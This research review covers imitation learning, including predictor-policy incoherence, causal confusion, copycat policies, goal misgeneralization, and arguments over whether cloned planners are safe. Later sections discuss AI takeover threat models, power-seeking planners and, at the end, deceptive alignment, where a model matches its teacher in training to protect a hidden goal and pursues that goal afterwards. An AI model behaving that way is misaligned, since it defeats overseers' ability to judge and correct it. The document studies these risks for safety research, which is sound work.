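The other failure can occur even if nothing about the game is hidden. It arises when the data come from players of different skill and the student is told to win. A Decision Transformer, for example, takes the result the user wants as part of its input and predicts what a player who got that result would have done.

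In this example, players choose a safe or a risky first move equally often. The safe move wins 60% of the time. The risky move wins only if the player follows it up correctly, which players in the data do half the time. Among the recorded wins, the share that began with the risky move is

$$P(\text{risky} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.25}{0.55} \approx 0.45$$

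The student therefore plays the risky move about 45% of the time. After that move, it always follows up correctly, because every recorded win after a risky move includes the correct follow-up. It would win every game if it always played the risky move, but it wins only about 78% because its first move depends on how well other players followed up, not on how well it would itself.

Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It gets worse as plans get longer. If the risky move needed five correct follow-ups and players found each one half the time, the student would choose the risky move only 5% of the time, even though it would still make all five follow-ups correctly.

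A student that copies a strong teacher imperfectly can make the opposite mistake. If the teacher always follows up correctly, it will always play the risky move, and so will the student. But if the student finds the follow-up only half the time, it wins 50% of its games, whereas it would have won 60% with the safe move.

### Retraining on the student's own actions

Both failures arise because the data describe the consequences of other players' actions. Douglas and colleagues therefore retrain the student on games it plays itself and their real outcomes. In the door game, the student would find no prize in half of the games where it went left, so after retraining it would correctly predict a 50% chance of winning. It would still win only half of its games, because it can't see the prize.

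In the game with safe and risky moves, the student repeatedly plays to win and then trains on its own games. Each round multiplies its odds of choosing the risky move by $1/0.6$.

| Rounds of retraining | Plays the risky move | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 78% |
| 1 | 58% | 83% |
| 2 | 70% | 88% |
| 3 | 79% | 92% |
| 10 | 99% | 99.7% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal policy in the limit. The proof covers games with a finite number of states and steps, where the player either gets a reward at the end or doesn't. The student must also start with a probability above zero of taking each action, including looking through the keyhole, because the process only reweights actions that the student already takes.

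Experiments with small transformers tested the theory. The first used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were always the same, and the other five varied from game to game. The teachers knew the whole code, but the student didn't. After flipping the uncertain switches, the student expected the lock to open, as it always had for the teachers. Retraining reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the student's expectation and the correct probability from 1.39 to 0.18. A student that was certain the lock would open when the true chance was one in four would score 1.39.

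But the student's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the other five once would try 6 of their 32 possible settings and open the lock 19% of the time. Retraining corrected the student's predictions but apparently didn't teach it to search through the remaining codes.

The second experiment used tic-tac-toe. A student trained on all 255,168 possible games played to win against a random opponent, then trained on 10,000 of its own games, in which it always moved first. The researchers repeated this and averaged the results of four runs, counting a draw as half a win. They measured incoherence as

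$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, \text{win})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

which adds up how much the instruction to win changes the student's choices in each state.

| Student playing to win | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 |

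The student played better after retraining, though still well short of a perfect player, who would beat a random opponent nearly every time. Its measured incoherence fell and then rose above its starting value. This doesn't contradict the theory, under which incoherence is only guaranteed to disappear in the limit. In the game with safe and risky moves, the first move's contribution to the measure grows from 0.004 to 0.032 after one round, even though the student plays better. But the rise also means the experiment doesn't confirm that less incoherence caused the higher scores. The student's score could have risen just because its own games were better examples than a collection of all possible games.

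### Whether feedback completes the agent

Structural goal-directedness requires selecting actions by their expected effect on a goal, but a student told to win selects actions by how often they accompanied winning in its data. These methods can select different actions when the teachers had hidden knowledge or when other players' later mistakes affected the results. A pure clone may therefore not be an agent, even if it predicts agents perfectly. Retraining the student on its own actions brings those frequencies closer to the actions' effects.

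The feedback has to include real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. A student that wrote imaginary records of the door game would still write "left, prize" and "right, prize", and it would have to open the door to find out that it is often wrong.

Feedback also requires someone to decide which outcomes count as wins, which imitation doesn't. Even then, feedback doesn't necessarily teach the student to search internally. In the game with safe and risky moves, the fully retrained student could follow a fixed rule to play the risky move and then the correct follow-up, without comparing any options.

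Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately keep these failures to limit what a powerful model can do as an agent. This limit could be fragile, because companies routinely train language models further on the models' own outputs, which Douglas and colleagues expect to reduce both failures.

### Evidence from language models

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models treat their own answers as evidence. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing or hiding its first answer and sometimes adding advice from a fictitious second model. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. Without advice,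 the model was overconfident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it could see its first answer, and by 0.001 when it couldn't.

The visible answer contained no new information, so this is close to the error that Ortega and colleagues describe. However, the effect vanished when the researchers told the model that the earlier answer came from another model of similar size. The researchers attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. Imitation could also explain it, because people usually have reasons for their own answers and stick to them, but have less reason to stick to someone else's. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see their earlier answers, which suggests that post-training doesn't reliably remove the effect.

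Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found a related effect in 22 open-weight models, including three base models. Armstrong filled in a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this shifted its answer to another question about chess. Removing a single direction from the model's internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the shift in every model. But in the main version of the test, the model answered as a random adult in an opinion survey. A real person's first answer is good evidence about their other opinions, so part of the shift may be a correct inference about the respondent.

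A model's earlier mistakes can also make it less accurate later. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, adding a number from a list at each turn. When the researchers put more errors into a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes at turn 100. They scored each update separately, so a wrong earlier total did not itself count as a new mistake. Models with over 200 billion parameters had the same weakness. A predictor that infers who is writing would be expected to do this, because earlier mistakes suggest a careless author.

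Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have made them aim for success rather than continue the pattern, which would support the idea that feedback turns predictors into better agents. But the models may instead have worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing those answers also helped models that didn't reason first, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

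An informed teacher can also make a student express too little doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), the teacher was a copy of the model with extra information in its context. The more information the teacher had, the less uncertainty the student expressed, even though the student trained on its own outputs. The student also got worse at mathematics, although earlier work had found that similar training improved accuracy on science questions, tool use and coding. Expressing doubt seems to help in some tasks. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score on a 30-problem math exam fell from 13.3% to 6.7% after it trained on 800 of its own correct solutions that expressed no doubt. The drop is only two problems, so it is weak evidence on its own.

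No one seems to have directly tested a language model for predictor-policy incoherence. A researcher could give a base model problems that can be solved by two methods, prompt it for correct solutions, and measure how often it succeeds when required to use each method. If the model, when free to choose, favored the method that works better for people over the one that works better for itself, it would be choosing as if a person were going to finish the solution.

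## Causal confusion and what the student responds to in new situations

In the game with two doors, the student went wrong because it could not see something the teacher had seen. A student that sees everything the teacher saw can still go wrong by responding to the wrong part of the scene. In causal confusion, an imitator relies on a feature that accompanies the teacher's action in the data but does not cause it. A confused student can match the recordings closely while ignoring what the teacher's goal depends on.

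### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues describe two imaginary driving students with the same design and training drives. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low loss, but only the second drives well. The first student has learned to brake when the light is on. Because the light comes on only after someone has braked, the first student may never start braking for a pedestrian.

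The extra information hurts because a student can get a lower loss by copying the previous action than by watching the road. Suppose the driver switches between braking and not braking once every 50 frames. A student that reads the previous action off the light and assigns a 98% probability to its being repeated has a loss of 0.098. Another student watches only the road, assigns its choice a probability of 95% and is right 95% of the time. This second student's loss is 0.199, about twice as high, although it would stop for most pedestrians and the first would stop for none. The ideal student would use the road to predict the switches, but this could lower the first student's loss by at most 0.098, so the student may not learn to do it.

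De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from driving in a realistic video game. Students that also saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than students that didn't, but drove only 54% as far. They also averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other students, though the numbers varied widely between runs.

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the student's input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they printed it on the screen as a symbol. Students that saw the previous action needed many more recordings to match those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the student with the symbol had lower loss on held-out recordings but scored lower in play. The researchers built these tasks to cause causal confusion, so the results don't show how common causal confusion is.

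### Testing for causes

Recordings alone may not reveal which feature is the cause. In MountainCar, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the teacher responds to the car's position and speed. The teacher's next action shared 0.71 bits of information with one of these causes, 0.38 with the other, and 0.65 with the previous action, which is not a cause. After de Haan and colleagues accounted for the previous situation and action, all three figures fell below 0.03, because the past already determines the present almost completely. Under a standard statistical test, none of the three would therefore have counted as a cause.

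Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any of the $2^n$ subsets of its $n$ input features. For each training example, the method picks a subset at random, hides the other features and marks the hidden ones in the network's input. This in effect trains a separate student for each hypothesis about which features the teacher responds to.

The researchers then test the hypotheses either by running the students and using the rewards to estimate which features help, or by asking the teacher what it would do in the situations where the students disagree most. In the car example, the students would disagree when a pedestrian steps out and the brake light is off, and the driver's answer would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that the light causes braking.

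With trial runs, the method found the right features after tens of attempts in both MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. GAIL, which trains a student to make its runs resemble the teacher's, needed about 1,500 attempts on Hopper. Asking the teacher also worked in both tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the teacher labels the situations the student gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In the Atari games, trial runs helped but asking the teacher did not. The trial-run version was therefore more successful, but it relied on rewards, which a pure clone never receives.

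*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs neither rewards nor further answers from the teacher. An engineer varies the starting situation at random and hides any feature that doesn't vary with it in a way that could explain the teacher's actions. For example, if pedestrians start in different places on different drives, the driver's braking will depend on their positions but the brake light in the first frame won't, so the method can hide the light. Under the paper's assumptions, the method never hides a real cause of the teacher's actions, but the engineer has to be able to set the starting situation.

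### Repeating the last action

The brake light reveals the previous action directly, but a student can often infer it from two successive camera images. The student may then learn to repeat that action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. For example, if a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green, a student that always repeats the driver's last action predicts every recorded action correctly except pulling away, so it never pulls away when it drives on the road. Wen and colleagues expect the problem to arise when the teacher's actions persist over time and the student can easily recover the last one from its input.

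The experiments used six simulated robots, and the students saw the joint positions at the present and previous moments. Another network predicted each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, it predicted the students' actions more accurately than the teacher's, and on the humanoid robot the squared error was about 38 times smaller. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some copies of a running robot never started to move.

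In five of the six tasks, students that saw two moments earned more than students that saw one, because speed can be calculated from two positions. Wen and colleagues therefore tried to keep the useful history and remove only the unwanted information. They trained a second network to predict the previous action from the student's internal summary of its input, and trained the student to make this prediction difficult. The second network also received the teacher's next action, so training didn't push the student to discard information that helped predict that action. They then added a penalty on the total amount of information in the summary.

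| Robot | One moment | Two moments | Two moments with the remedy | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The figures are average rewards. The teacher also saw speeds and forces, so causal confusion doesn't explain the whole gap between it and the students. On Hopper, a version of the remedy without the final penalty had more than ten times the ordinary clone's squared error in predicting the teacher's next action, but earned over twice the reward (683 against 293). Someone choosing between these two students by their error on recordings would have picked the worse one.

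### Whether the problem is causal

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reject the causal diagnosis. In de Haan and colleagues' tasks, the student sees everything that affects the teacher's action. A driver who sees a clear road and a lit brake light will release the brake whether that situation arose naturally or someone arranged it, so $P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s)$. A student with enough capacity and enough data from every situation would therefore learn to do the same.

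On this account, the failure comes from too little data or too limited a network, made worse by feedback. One mistaken press of the pedal turns on the light, so the student presses again and moves further from the recorded situations. Spencer and colleagues regard this as a conspicuous case of the ordinary shift between the situations the teacher met and those the student meets, not a separate problem. They make an exception for teachers that use information hidden from the student, as in the door game, where even unlimited data wouldn't help.

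"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" distinguishes three levels of difficulty. If the network can represent the teacher's policy, more data can bring the error down to zero. If it can't, and the student reaches situations that the teacher never visits, the student's shortfall relative to the teacher over $H$ steps can grow as $\epsilon H^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate per step. The student then needs further help from the teacher. In the intermediate case, the network can't represent the policy, but the teacher visits every situation at least occasionally. If the student visits no situation more than $C$ times as often as the teacher does, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to $C\epsilon H$.

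In the intermediate case, an engineer with a simulator can find out where the student goes and give each recorded example the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{d_{\text{student}}(s)}{d(s)}$$

where $d_{\text{student}}(s)$ and $d(s)$ are the frequencies with which the student and the teacher visit situation $s$. If the teacher's brake light is on with a clear road in one frame in 1,000, and the student's in one frame in 10, those examples count 100 times as much. With accurate weights, the factor $C$ disappears from the bound.

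To test how serious the problem is, Spencer and colleagues cloned teachers on seven standard control tasks, using 25 recorded runs for each. The clones nearly always scored within the teacher's margin of error. On the walking robot, for example, the clone scored 5,349 points and the teacher 5,496. Wen and colleagues' much worse result on a similar robot came from students that weren't given speeds as input. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which others had reported poor cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different networks. Because plain cloning did so well, these tasks could not be used to show that the weighting helps.

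Their argument is sound where the recordings cover the situation. Drivers often release the brake when the road clears, so a better network or more data could teach a student to do the same. But sensible drivers don't sit braking on an empty motorway, so the recordings don show what to do if a student's own mistake puts it there. Its behavior then depends on which features it learned to rely on. The causal description is more useful in that case, even if limited data caused the reliance.

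### A misplaced reflex and a wrong goal

Two different failures can look like confident, purposeful mistakes. A student that brakes whenever a light is on has a misplaced reflex, meaning a fixed response to the wrong cue, and isn't trying to bring about any outcome. In goal misgeneralization, the student does choose its actions by their effect on an outcome, but not the outcome the teacher was after.

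In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. They report that robots trained with existing methods could come to rely on the bowl and fail to make coffee when it was missing. If someone moved the cup to the other end of the counter and the arm went to the empty spot beside the bowl, it might be representing that spot as a target and choosing movements that lead there, or the sight of the bowl might be triggering a learned series of movements.

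As with the block in the corridor, putting a box in the arm's usual path would help to tell a wrong goal from a misplaced reflex. An arm with the wrong goal would go around the box, if it can, and end up beside the bowl, while an arm with a misplaced reflex would push against the box.

A student that tries another method when its usual one fails shows that it is pursuing a goal, but its mistakes may then come from false beliefs. For example, a driving student might aim to avoid collisions and treat a lit brake light as a sign that someone is in the road. If the brake pedal stopped working while the light was on, this student would reach for the handbrake even on an empty road, while a student with only the reflex would keep pressing the pedal. The first student would share the teacher's goal but need correcting about what the light means.

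Neither de Haan and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues ran a test of this kind, but the copycat robots' behavior still looks more like reflex than pursuit of a goal. A robot trained to run that never leaves its starting position is not approaching any outcome, and "repeat the last action" predicts its behavior better than any goal would.

### Imitators that experiment

Cloning doesn't always produce reflexes of this kind. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) cloned an expert that works out causes by experiment. Each episode has five variables, A to E, connected by a new set of causal links. The expert first sets each variable in turn and observes what changes. It then receives a cue naming one variable and takes the action that will raise that variable most. For example, if raising B lowers E, the expert can raise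 E by lowering B.

In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The student experimented, found the link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. A rule such as "never use D to raise E" would have fit the training data, and the network's design did not build in the assumption that D works like the other variables. The student's choices also matched the expert's more closely than the choices of four simpler methods did, including one that repeats whichever experiment gave the target its highest value.

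In a second version, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The student learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations missing from its training data.

Several conditions made this possible. The recordings contained experiments and their results, and the expert began each episode knowing no more than the student did, so its actions didn't depend on hidden knowledge. The student could also act for itself during the test, and in follow-up experiments observation alone was not enough. The training data was unlimited and covered many causal structures, each of them small and without loops. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that learning from recordings is as good as learning by acting, and they expect further training through action to give more robust results.

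In a harder task with images, the student had to change objects and pick them up to find out whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It learned this more readily when it also had to predict written explanations during training. In another version, the rewarded object always stood out in all three ways, so the actions were consistent with choosing by any of them. Students that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

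Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, on a written version of this task. They gave it four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. The model could solve cases in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

The test with the new link from D to E is close to a blocked-route test, because the student reached a named outcome in a way its teacher never had. But the link was in place from the start of the episode, and the student had a set period to experiment before it had to act. A stricter test would cut the link after the student had begun to rely on it. The teacher never went back to experimenting once it had started to act, so a faithful clone might keep changing D after the cut.

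### More data and more varied data

Large datasets have not removed causal confusion from robots. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The spoon task and the Coke task came from different parts of the training data, which suggests that the models were responding to the scene rather than the instruction. Because picking up a can is a complete task, a useful follow-up would be to block the arm's path and see whether it still reached the can.

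The researchers trace the problem to how people collect the data. The dataset combines many smaller ones, each recorded in a few places with a few tasks, so the background reveals which tasks are likely. Suppose there are $m$ collections of equal size, each with $k$ object positions and $k$ camera viewpoints that appear in no other collection. Within a collection, every combination is equally common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence between position and viewpoint (their normalized mutual information) is then

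$$\bar I = \frac{\log_2 m}{\log_2 m + \log_2 k}$$

Xing and colleagues derive the dependence for two collections, which is 0.2 when each has 16 positions and viewpoints. With 27 such collections, the number in the version of the dataset they analyzed, it rises to 0.54. Adding more separate collections therefore strengthens the shortcut, while adding variety within each one weakens it slowly. Overlap works better, since the dependence would be zero if every collection used the same positions and viewpoints equally often. Xing and colleagues also report that altering existing recordings to add variety and overlap reduced the problem, both in simulation and on a real robot.

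The problem persists in the robot models described in *CofactVLA* (2026), which respond to prominent objects or familiar layouts instead of their instructions. The paper's method also computes what the robot would do with the instruction hidden, and uses this to reduce the influence of the picture. The reported success rate on a real robot in unfamiliar conditions rose by 52.3 percentage points, so the system it improved on must have failed more than half the time.

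Teachers can also indicate what they are responding to. Dai and colleagues had people attach markers to the relevant objects and describe them in words. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes as they played 15 Atari games, then trained students to concentrate their internal activity where the players had looked. This raised scores over plain cloning by an average of 13.0% in the ordinary versions of the games and 27.1% in versions with the previous action printed on the screen. In Q\*bert, the printed action cut the plain clone's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised it to 5,840. The method can help a student ignore a symbol in the corner of the screen, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues say it isn't designed for the copycat problem, in which the misleading information comes from changes over time.

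## Which goal an optimizing student would pursue

Suppose a cloned student contains a planner. A planner chooses actions to achieve some objective, but the recordings contain only the teacher's actions. The student's objective could be the teacher's goal, another goal that would have led to the same actions in the recordings, or accurate prediction of the teacher.

### Two ways to combine planning and imitation

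Yudkowsky doubts that training on human thoughts can produce powerful systems, because so much of human thinking is hidden. In a 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano gave roughly even odds that such training would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world. A commenter on the post pointed out that a system trained this way might optimize because it copies people who optimize, or it might imitate people because doing so serves its own objective.

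A student trained to imitate a chess engine could aim to win or to predict the engine's moves. Suppose the engine searches six half-moves ahead and the student can search ten. In one position, the engine takes a pawn because its search stops before the eighth half-move, when it will lose its queen. A student that has copied the goal of winning, and uses its full search, leaves the pawn alone. A student that aims to predict the engine uses the extra search to work out what the engine will overlook, and takes the pawn. The second student has a lower cloning loss in such positions, but where six half-moves are enough, both students play the same moves and the loss doesn't distinguish them.

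The commenter thought the language models of 2022 optimized mostly because they copied people, since it was easier to get them to plan by having them continue a person's planning than by giving them a prediction that required solving a hard problem. Another commenter expected this to change as models got better at predicting people. A complete description of a human brain is very long, so a preference for short descriptions might favor an agent that works out what people would do from how the world works. A third replied that some short descriptions take a very long time to run, which counts against them in a network with limited computation. None of them had measurements of what training favors.

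In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Evan Hubinger distinguished outer alignment, which means fitting the loss function to what people want, from inner alignment, which means fitting the model's actual objective to the loss. These terms are slightly awkward for cloning, because the loss rewards matching the teacher. Strictly speaking, a student of Stockfish is inner-aligned if it aims to predict Stockfish but not if it aims to win, even though the engineer may well have wanted a student that aims to win.

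Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that aiming to predict well might be harmful. He reasoned that predicting very well requires deciding what to think about, that a component making those decisions has accuracy as its goal, and that control over humanity would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that such a component needs some model of what its choices do. The simplest model that fits its experience covers only the computation that ends when the network outputs a prediction. Before that point, its choices have never visibly affected anything else, and whatever happens afterward is irrelevant to its goal. Detailed knowledge of Earth wouldn't show it how its choices could affect the world, because knowing what a computer does is different from knowing what would happen if it did something else.

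This reply fits pure cloning well, since the student's predictions never change the recordings. It is weaker when engineers retrain a student on the results of its own actions, because the student's outputs then affect its data.

### Many goals for the same actions

Suppose a teacher weighs time against money when choosing routes for a delivery van. It pays a toll of $t$ dollars to save $m$ minutes whenever $m > wt$, where $w$ is the number of minutes a dollar is worth to it. In the recordings, it pays \$3 to save ten minutes and refuses to pay \$9 for the same saving. Any $w$ between 1.11 and 3.33 explains both choices. If a new road saves ten minutes for \$5, a student with $w = 1.5$ pays and a student with $w = 3$ doesn't, though both fit the recordings perfectly.

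Recordings with other tolls would narrow the range for $w$, but they would not narrow the weights on considerations that never came up. If no recorded route passes a school, students that put very different weights on avoiding schools will have the same loss. A goal that values every route equally also fits the data, in the weak sense that it makes every choice one of the best. Preferring goals that sharply predict the teacher's choices would rule out that goal, but goals that differ only in their weight on avoiding schools would still be tied.

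The standard early example of goal misgeneralization is a 2021 CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin. The agent was small and learned from reward, but imitating an expert player would have left the same ambiguity. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so recordings of the expert would have fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. A more capable student couldn't determine which goal was right by fitting those recordings better.

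### How much past behavior reveals

The student's beliefs are another source of uncertainty. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an observer can predict an agent in a new environment from its behavior in an old one. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, and that its beliefs about each action's results are correct in the old environment. The observer knows the agent's goal and sees the results of every action, but can't see its causal model.

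Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to make as many patients healthy as possible. Blood pressure, which has two possible levels, also affects the outcome. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one of those levels. Two causal models can make the same predictions for everything the AI has seen but different predictions for these patients.

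| Situation | Healthy with A | Healthy with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model chooses B for the new patients, and an AI with the second chooses A. An AI's earlier behavior does not show which model it has.

The observer can still limit how far apart the two treatments could be in the agent's estimation. Let $\Delta$ be the advantage the agent expects from B under the new condition $z$, and $P(z)$ the share of the original patients who already met that condition. If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the result is

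$$G - \big(1-P(z)\big) \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; G + \big(1-P(z)\big)$$

where $G$ is the share of all original patients who met the condition and were healthy with B, minus the same share for A. In the example, 40% of patients already had the relevant blood pressure. B worked for all of them and A for half, so $G$ is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The other 60% could respond in any way once the drug changes their blood pressure, so $\Delta$ lies anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure and responded in the same proportions, $G$ would be 0.45 and the range 0.35 to 0.55. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose A.

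Past behavior therefore rules out an action only when the new condition was already common enough. Bellot and colleagues prove that this requirement is exact. Whenever the observed advantage is too small, some causal model fits all the behavior and makes the other action better. Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, its earlier behavior doesn't rule out any action.

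Uncertainty about the AI's goal widens the range of possible values for B's advantage. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health, which counts at least 90% of the patients measured as healthy as healthy. The lower limit then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we assume nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured one, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

These limits are probably optimistic for a cloned student. Recordings of a good teacher contain few bad actions, so the student has little opportunity to learn what those actions lead to, and the assumption that it has correct beliefs about every action is doubtful. However, the limits apply only when behavior is the sole evidence. Knowing the causal structure narrows them, and examining the student's internal computation might too.

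### A planner without the teacher's limits

If the data leave several objectives tied, the student's inductive biases decide between them. David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a bias toward simplicity could favor a dangerous one:

1. A flexible model with a preference for simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which includes planning.
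2. The approximation won't be exact.
3. The student may therefore run a planning process whose aims differ from the person's. Such a planner is likely to adopt subgoals that help with almost any aim, and to be dangerous.

In his example, a person plans only a limited distance ahead, or wants only a limited amount of something, and a student learns the same planning without the limit.

Suppose a teacher plans ten steps ahead, and engineers record it only in ten-step episodes. At each step, the teacher can gather one coin or plant a tree that yields 20 coins twelve steps later. No tree yields coins before the episode ends, so the teacher always gathers. A planner with an unlimited horizon would also always gather, because it accounts for the episode's end. The two would therefore behave identically in every recording, however many the engineers make.

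If both run for 100 steps, the teacher's planning horizon still ends before the harvest, so it gathers 100 coins. The planner with no horizon plants a tree at each of the first 88 steps, gathers for the last 12 and ends with 1,772 coins. Short episodes don't reveal this difference. It would matter more with money or influence in place of trees, because acquiring resources means giving something up now for a later benefit.

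It is less clear whether training would favor the planner with no horizon. That planner has a shorter description because it omits the ten-step limit. But a network with a fixed number of layers can't search indefinitely, and looking more than ten steps ahead uses capacity without reducing the loss on ten-step episodes. A student could avoid the long search by learning which situations are valuable in the long run, but it wouldn't learn that from recordings that end after ten steps. The danger is greater for a student that already has long-range knowledge from other training.

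Krueger was very uncertain about how much the problem matters. He noted that mistakes in copying a person might be fairly harmless and that engineers could choose models that can't plan. He also pointed out that a person may know things the student doesn't, so the student could learn a quite different way of reaching the same decisions.

### The case that imitating people is safe

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator should be hard to tell from a person. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had, so an imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be easy to tell from a person. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a very careful argument, and they answer six attempts at one, including Krueger's.

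They argue against Krueger that a predictor has to fit its whole dataset. Perhaps people happened to act optimally in a few contexts, where "do whatever best achieves X" is a simpler description than "do what a person would do". A model of all the data would then need one rule for most contexts and special rules for those few, which is more complicated than a single account of human behavior. And if optimal planning includes taking over the world to ensure success, even very thorough human effort differs from it, because no one has ever acted that way in any context.

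The orchard example shows when this works. Suppose the planner with no horizon has a description ten bits shorter, which gives it prior odds of $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. Each planner gives its preferred action a probability of 99%, to allow for slips. Any number of ten-step recordings would leave the odds unchanged. In a 100-step recording, each early step at which the teacher gathers is 99 times as likely under the true horizon, so two such steps multiply the odds by 9,801 and put the true horizon ahead by nearly ten to one. A small amount of data can therefore overcome a large advantage in simplicity, but only if it covers situations where the two planners would act differently. Human records do cover long periods in which people could have pursued more money or power and mostly stopped at some point, so the argument is fairly strong in their case.

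When a critic made a similar point in an online discussion, Krueger called it a very good argument. He replied that a neural network may first learn to plan in general and only later learn the restrictions that make the planning human, with a dangerous period in between. In ordinary cloning the student doesn't act until training is over, so this matters mainly if engineers use the student too early or if the training data never teaches the restrictions.

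Cohen and Hutter also answer Yudkowsky's claim that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. They accept that it may, but argue that a planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and that it outputs only a plan. If the plan is to manufacture computers by sending emails and spending money from a bank account, calling the subroutine to predict a person doesn't send the emails or spend the money.

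This rules out one way a student that contains a planner could come to pursue a goal, in which the planning subroutine stops performing its role in the student and acts for itself. The student can still pursue the teacher's goal in the ordinary way, by outputting the next action in the teacher's plan. If it predicts what a planning teacher would do next, and engineers connect its output to an email account, it sends the first email of the plan. It then predicts the next step, and its behavior pursues the teacher's goal for as long as its predictions are good.

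Two of the remaining arguments are more exotic. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a powerful predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will at some point insert errors that serve their own interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that this hypothesis must still specify which world the beings chose to copy and where in it the data come from, so a hypothesis without the beings is simpler and fits equally well. The other argument comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator concludes that its own text is the origin story of a superintelligence and continues it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would describe a takeover without containing a plan that works. This is a good reply to the concern about extinction, but an imitator with access to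 real tools could do lesser harm with a plan that a human author does know how to write.

### A planner that imitates as a means

Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive alignment is the hardest case for anyone who judges a student by its training behavior. Applied to cloning, the argument is that a student might contain a planner that has its own goal and understands its situation. The planner would know that training changes the network's parameters whenever the network fails to match the teacher, and that its outputs will later affect the world. It would therefore match the teacher during training to protect its goal, then pursue that goal once training is over. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues more generally that above some level of capability, a very wide range of motivations would produce a low loss, because a low loss helps an AI keep its influence.

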